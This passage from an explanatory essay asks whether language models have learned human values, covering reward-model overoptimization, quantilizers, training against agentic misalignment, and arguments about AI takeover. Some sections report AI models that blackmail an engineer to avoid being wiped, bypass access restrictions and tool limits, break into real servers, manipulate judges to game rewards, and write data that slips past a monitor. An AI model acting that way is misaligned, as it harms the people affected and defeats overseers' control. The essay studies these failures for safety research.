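The model would also have to predict better than simply assuming that nobody changes sides. If 20 out of 100 people do change, that assumption is right about 80 people but misses every change. A model that picked 20 people at random as the ones who would change would find about four of them and be right about roughly 68 people overall. A model that picked 20 and was right about 15 of them would be right about 90 people overall, which would be good evidence that it had captured something about how those people reflect.

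A result like that would support Leike's plan, which concerns the outcome of a short discussion. Extrapolated volition concerns what people would want after much longer reflection. Researchers could get closer to that by surveying the same people again five years later. By then some would have changed their minds because of a good argument, and others because of an illness, a new job or a new party leader. Someone would have to decide which of these changes count as reflection.

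## Does a language model's judgment of value survive optimization?

Even a model that predicted people's considered judgments well would get some cases wrong. If it were used only to rate plans that people had already thought of, most of its ratings would be right. But Shah's standard was a function that a far more capable AI could safely maximize. Such an AI would search for the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highest because it is very good or because the model badly overrates it.

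### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to optimize against a score is best-of-n sampling: generate n candidates, score them all and keep the top one. Suppose an AI drafts plans for improving Maria's health and a language model scores them. The plans' true quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the plan's true quality plus an independent random error with the same mean and standard deviation. On average, the winning plan's true quality is then half its score. The best-scoring of 10 plans has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. With 1,000 plans, those averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so generating more plans still improves the one selected, even though its score overstates its quality.

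The example can also include a rare, large error. One plan in 1,000 is a crash diet with a quality of −5, but its description is so persuasive that it scores 10.

| Plans searched (n) | Chance of choosing a crash diet | Average score of the choice | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 4% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −2.3 |

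The scorer is equally accurate in every row. True quality peaks at around 40 plans and then falls, while the score keeps rising, so someone who saw only the scores would think the plans were still improving.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that a rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that exploit the scorer, and that these are hard to notice while optimization is weak.

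### Where true quality starts to fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labeled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each small model and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following a different formula for each method:

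- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how much the small model's errors reduce the gold score later. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, and returns to its starting value at d = 4, or about 24 million.

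Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and those trained on more data withstood optimization better. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in InstructGPT's training, had about the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

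These experiments treat the gold model as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores any gap between the labels and what people really want, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof for one of the harder problems in that gap. Raters' preference for answers that agree with them, for example, would add further error.

More ratings help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

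√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. Doubling the achievable improvement means raising M to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The theory behind the formula assumes that the quality of one response reveals nothing about another's, which is too pessimistic for a pretrained model. But the formula also fitted experiments with real pretrained models closely.

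### Searching every word

Researchers can also search a reward model directly for what it scores highest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten public reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They scored every possible token as a one-word answer to what is "the greatest thing ever", the same test used in the later comparison of Llama and Gemma reward models.

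Many of the top answers were sensible. One model put forms of "love" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model from the same developer put "freedom" first. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. More worryingly, both also ranked ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", among the lowest. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in the rejected examples of training data meant to make models harmless.

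The researchers then had the models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that visitors to a public website had also ranked. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' and 0.55 with one another's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. When the researchers used an algorithm to search for high-scoring longer answers, many of the top results were ungrammatical, including one that contained the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

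The website's visitors were not a representative sample. Reward models also normally score whole replies, so these inputs are unusual for them. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how far such quirks affect the language models that developers train. But unusual inputs matter most for the 2018 standard, because a strong search will find them. For example, an AI that maximized the scores of the model that ranked "Sports bra" first might make as many sports bras as it could.

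### Judges that reason

A language model might be harder to exploit as a judge if it reasons step by step before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without, and then trained language models to get high scores from the smaller judges.

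With training judges that didn't reason, the result resembled Gao and colleagues'. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Using a larger training judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With training judges that had learned to reason from the gold judge's reasoning, the gold judge's scores kept rising too.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model with some of the highest scores had learned to write text that manipulated judges, often without doing what the user had asked. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to add a warning about the trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model, a small version of Llama, to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons. Newer judges may resist this trick, but the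 small model discovered it through training alone, against much more capable judges.

Accuracy on ordinary responses didn't predict which judges would stay reliable under optimization. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet under optimization, the gold scores collapsed with the first judge and rose with the second. This matters for Barnett's standard of matching an average person's judgment, because two judges can match a standard about equally well and still behave very differently when optimized against.

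### How much a safe objective has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approached the problem mathematically. They proved a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain if a very capable AI is to maximize it safely:

information ≥ D / a

Here a is the probability that a capable AI could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it tried. D is larger when the required performance is further above what an AI would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal. For example, if those two levels are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits, and if a is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. It needs this many because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so it has to identify a great many of them.

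Pretraining text contains far more than 2.3 billion bits, although most of it isn't about what people value. Marklund and colleagues think a realistic task would require far more, perhaps terabytes for each of millions of outcomes. But their theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about similar ones, whereas language models are useful largely because they generalize. A second theorem lets the AI generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. The researchers argue that the requirement would still be enormous, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. Until then, the theorems don't settle whether a language model could supply a safe objective.

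### Does anyone still build maximizers?

One reply is that the 2018 standard no longer applies, because nobody builds the kind of AI it was meant for. A chatbot doesn't list possible futures, look up their utilities and choose the best. In the comments on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah leaned toward the view that explicit maximizers of expected utility were the wrong framework. He pointed to work in which a person and a robot together optimize something, but the robot doesn't maximize an explicit utility function.

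The reply is right about finished assistants, but training them still involves a search for high scores. The small Llama model learned to exploit its judges without an explicit utility function, because training reinforced whatever they scored highly. Liu and colleagues describe training against reward models or model judges as the main approach for tasks whose answers can't be checked directly, which include most questions of value.

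Developers are extending this kind of training to new subjects. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses model judges to train language models on medical and scientific questions, then evaluates the results with a stronger model. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that rewards rose throughout training, including on held-out questions, but the researchers had not yet measured how well their judge agreed with people. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, rewards could rise either because the answers improved or because the model got better at tricking the judge.

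The reply therefore weakens the standard. A judge's verdicts need only be safe to maximize at the strength of optimization that developers apply. Developers evidently meet this standard well enough for ordinary conversation, since today's assistants are useful. But optimization gets stronger as training runs get longer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the models had discovered an effective strategy. A shorter test might have missed the faster rise.

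The stakes are also higher when the score depends on results in the world rather than the text of a reply. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid and is rewarded for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. Training that rewarded fewer outages is enough to produce this behavior, even if the agent has no explicit utility function.

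### Optimizing less

If strong optimization causes the trouble, an AI could optimize less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a design by its researcher Jessica Taylor, the quantilizer, which works in three steps:

1. Start from a base distribution of actions that are probably safe, such as what people would do.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Choose at random from a top fraction, q, in proportion to how likely each action was in the base distribution.

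Sampling only from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by a utility function, makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. If q is 10%, the expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, however wrong the utility function is.

If one in every 1,000 of Maria's plans is a crash diet, a maximizer with enough plans to search will choose a crash diet. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% will choose a crash diet 1% of the time, and the average quality of its choices is about 1.2, close to the peak for best-of-n. If it draws from the top 1%, the average is still about 1.2, but the chance of a crash diet rises to 10%. If it draws from the top 0.1%, it always chooses one.

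A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, points out that best-of-n with a modest n is nearly the same as quantilization. The commenter also explains that if we know only that the possible harm is low on average under the base distribution, no other method gets more utility than quantilization for the same worst-case limit on expected harm.

The guarantee covers only single choices. If Maria's AI makes 100 independent choices from the top 10%, the chance of at least one crash diet is 63%. The guarantee also depends on a safe base distribution, and it limits how far the AI can surpass people. If only one human plan in a million is brilliant, the AI has to draw from about the top millionth to choose brilliant plans reliably, which raises the limit on harm to a million times the base level. Shah worried that people would abandon safe methods that stop near the human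 level.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One task scored a hopping robot on how far it leaned forward, and an AI that maximized this score fell over. Quantilizers based on human play did better than full optimizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. Carey also showed that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the score can underrate an action.

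Newer methods adjust the strength of optimization in other ways. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) randomizes the number of candidates and uses one setting to control the average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical responses, where the reward model is least reliable. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried softer selection on models that control robots and found only a modest benefit, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

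The main difficulty is finding the right level of optimization. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, even a little information about people's preferences can make some weak level of optimization better than none. They call this Goldilocks' Law. But their theorem doesn't identify that level. In Maria's example it is about 40 plans. Because the scores keep rising past that point, someone has to measure true quality separately to find it.

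### A test of safety under optimization

A convincing test would fix a language model's verdicts in advance and optimize against them with increasing strength, using best-of-n, reinforcement learning and direct searches for exploits. At each level of optimization, people with time, expert help and information about the consequences would evaluate the results. Another language model could not make the final evaluation, because the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment judged the manipulation favorably.

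A model would pass only if true quality rose or leveled off as the search got stronger, well beyond the strength developers planned to use. A model whose average advice was excellent would still fail if it occasionally left people far worse off than no advice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests two reference points for judging such bad results: the value people would have if nobody deployed the AI, and the usually much lower value of an outcome unrelated to their preferences.

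Evaluators who checked 3,000 of the chosen plans and found no disaster could be 95% confident that the disaster rate was below 1 in 1,000 at that strength of search. A search ten times as strong would need a new test, because it might find exploits the weaker one missed. Where people disagree about what is good, the evaluators would also need a normative assumption about whose settled judgment counts.

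Passing the test would be good evidence that the verdicts were safe for systems no stronger than those used in it. But Shah's standard concerns an AI far more capable than people, which could search in ways the testers cannot. To trust the verdicts with such an AI, people would need another reason to expect no new exploits, such as a detailed understanding of how the model arrives at its scores.

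## Does a model that knows human values act on them?

A model could judge plans well and still behave badly when it carries one out. The 2018 essays set this problem aside by assuming an AI that perfectly maximizes whatever utility function it has learned, and asked only whether the function would be right. A language model that ignores its own moral judgments is therefore not evidence for or against their arguments. But even if those arguments were wrong, it would not follow that a model that knows human values acts on them. As Yudkowsky objected to Barnett, an AI can predict what people approve of without preferring it.

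Suppose Maria has an AI agent run her errands online. If she asks it whether an assistant should secretly get around a pharmacy's purchase limit, it says no and explains why. She can't tell from that answer whether it will stop at the limit when it is halfway through her order. The usual way to find out is to put it in that position.

### Learning from advice

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models knowingly blackmailed him. In a typical explanation, the model granted that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead, reasoning that it could not pursue the goal in its instructions once it was wiped.

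Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of changing this in Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its rate of misbehavior over three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
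| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first set of examples showed the right behavior every time but helped only a little. Training on advice worked much better, although the advice looked much less like the tests, where the model faces the dilemma itself and can act instead of only talking to a person who faces one. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehavior. Training on temptations like those in the tests improved the test results without a matching improvement on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training.

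Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, then rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehavior rose to 19%. So Sonnet 4 could produce the material that corrected its own behavior when it had the constitution to consult. This suggests that it mostly lacked a habit of applying what it knew. It may also have lacked some knowledge. When Kutasov and colleagues used a preference model from RLHF to select examples of good behavior, the results were worse than with a language model as judge. They think the preference model poorly captured what good behavior looks like in such situations.

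They attribute the original failures to Claude's safety training having consisted almost entirely of chats, so that when the model was given tools and a dramatic situation, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. In one of the tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. But these models, like Opus 4.5, still gave different answers about what Claude believes and about what they themselves believe. A model can apparently learn to describe a good character accurately without fully adopting that character.

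The improvement from the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that stage used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it encouraged the same behavior. A harder test would use tasks that reward cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat on such tasks. They also can't fully explain why the methods work, and they ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

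Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly had models read synthetic documents, before alignment training, about a specification of how the model should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had read about. Examples of an assistant asking Maria before it spends her money fit both a concern for her wishes and a desire to avoid complaints, so what the model learned earlier can determine which one it adopts.

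Corrections for particular faults can also generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress, which they could not do for a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

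### On real websites

Anthropic's Jack Lindsey is less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious kind of training mainly fixed the behavior it targeted. It is still unclear how broadly the better methods generalize.

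Some evidence comes from Claude's behavior outside fictional scenarios. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
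- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Still, if a user had described these plans to a current model and asked for advice, it would probably have objected to most of them.

In more serious cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. The test instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer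 look, so dividing four by 481 million would not give the failure rate.

A model that breaks into a real server after being told that everything is simulated may care about the server's owner but wrongly believe the server is simulated, or it may know the server is real and not care. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such break-ins to the company's own security failures and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, since a model may conclude that a server is simulated partly because that conclusion lets it finish the task.

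The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions, so a configuration error does not explain every case. Researchers can investigate why a model acted as it did by reading its written reasoning or inspecting its internal activity. Lindsey warns that written reasoning may become less useful for this, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

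### What insecure code teaches

The effects of training can also spread much further than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was just as insecure.

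One explanation is that each training example is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model initially gives 99% probability to a conscientious assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The conscientious assistant would hide a security flaw in a user's code once in 1,000 requests, and the malicious one would do so once in two. Because the malicious assistant is 500 times as likely to hide a flaw, a single example of a hidden flaw lowers the probability of the conscientious assistant from 99% to about 17%. If the user had asked for the flaw for a class, both would have complied equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 99%.

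Real training is far more gradual than this, since most of GPT-4o's answers remained acceptable after thousands of examples. But the explanation would also fit the Sonnet 4 results. An AI that silently passes up a chance to blackmail someone may be decent, or it may expect to get caught. Explaining what is wrong with blackmail is better evidence of decency.

Emergent misalignment can be read as support for the view that language models have learned human values. Training on insecure code can bring out contempt for people only if the model connects the two, most likely through a general concept of bad conduct learned from human writing. If the model links different kinds of bad conduct in this way, it may also link different kinds of good conduct, and a small amount of the right training could improve its behavior in many settings at once. The experiment with advice looks like an example of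 this.

It can equally seem like bad news. Training on a few thousand examples of bad code was enough to make GPT-4o behave badly, so its earlier training can't have made its good conduct very stable. The model had learned about both decent and malicious characters, and its developers had made the decent one the default. Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name, which suggests that its good conduct wasn't very stable either.

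Both readings can be right, because the first is about what a model has learned about good conduct and the second is about how reliably it acts on that knowledge. The first may encourage someone who wants a statement of human values, but Maria, who has given an agent her credit card, has more reason to care about the second.

Later work has shown that the training data that causes the problem can be hard to recognize. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which training on individually harmless biographical facts produced broad misalignment. In their own study, they told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing an automated monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behavior in fiction and role-play. Stories can therefore make a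 model worse as well as better, and the monitor did not reliably detect which stories would do harm. However, the test deliberately favored Claude, which could practice against the monitor, and the monitor is only one of several defenses that Anthropic uses.

### How human do an AI's motives have to be?

If good conduct is only a default, a model's underlying motives may be quite unlike a person's. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this would be fatal. In their view, current methods produce AIs with a messy set of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. They argue that the world such an AI would most like is worthless by human standards, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create it.

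In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the first step and denies that the rest follows. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution, which rewarded people for spreading their genes but didn't make them want to. Carlsmith points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to turn into a motive, whereas a language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before anyone trains it to behave well. The model could understand these concepts without caring about them, but learning them early makes them more likely to shape its motives. He also criticizes pessimists for learning from AI's failures while ignoring its successes. Even so, he finds it quite plausible that current models have strange motives and that later ones will too.

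Carlsmith mainly argues that safety doesn't require exactly right motives. It would if the goal were what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people trust to shape the future without accepting correction from them. Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in such a system, and that current techniques can't produce values good enough for it. This largely grants the conclusion of the 2018 essays. But he thinks developers should aim instead for AI that follows instructions and refuses to go "rogue" (for example, to resist shutdown or seize power).

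Such a refusal applies to actions, not to their long-term results. An agent that refuses to lie won't tell one lie now even to avoid telling five later. Suppose Maria's agent has an odd idea of honesty, and will flatter a shop assistant but won't round a price to the nearest dollar. This does little harm on her errands, but an AI that rearranged the world to maximize that idea of honesty could do great harm. Carlsmith compares cases like Maria's to image recognition, where a program may misread a doctored picture that would fool no person and still be reliable enough to use.

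He also argues that an AI can want some power without trying to seize it. The AI might be fairly content without power, object to the methods it would have to use, or fear the consequences of failing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a takeover to be so easy that even a slight desire would be enough. That may be true of a superintelligence, but people can restrict the options of the less capable systems that come first.

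The weak point is that developers will want some AIs to pursue long-term results. An AI working hard toward a result will look for the nearest method its scruples don't rule out, which puts some of the same pressure on those scruples that over-optimization puts on a reward model. Claude did this on a small scale when it used link shorteners to get past its tool's limits. The workaround did little damage, which fits Carlsmith's view that imperfect motives can be tolerable in today's systems. A more capable agent would find more workarounds, and Carlsmith admits that the stranger an agent's motives are, the harder it is to predict which workarounds it will accept.

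In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) likewise distinguishes present models from future ones. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after idealized reflection, he would probably choose Claude, though he calls it a close decision. He remains very worried about later systems. Carlsmith hopes that the first AIs able to do much of alignment research will be about as reliable as current models, so that people can use them to make the next generation safer. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from taking power, and if people ever have to do so, he wants them to stop relying on those motives quickly.
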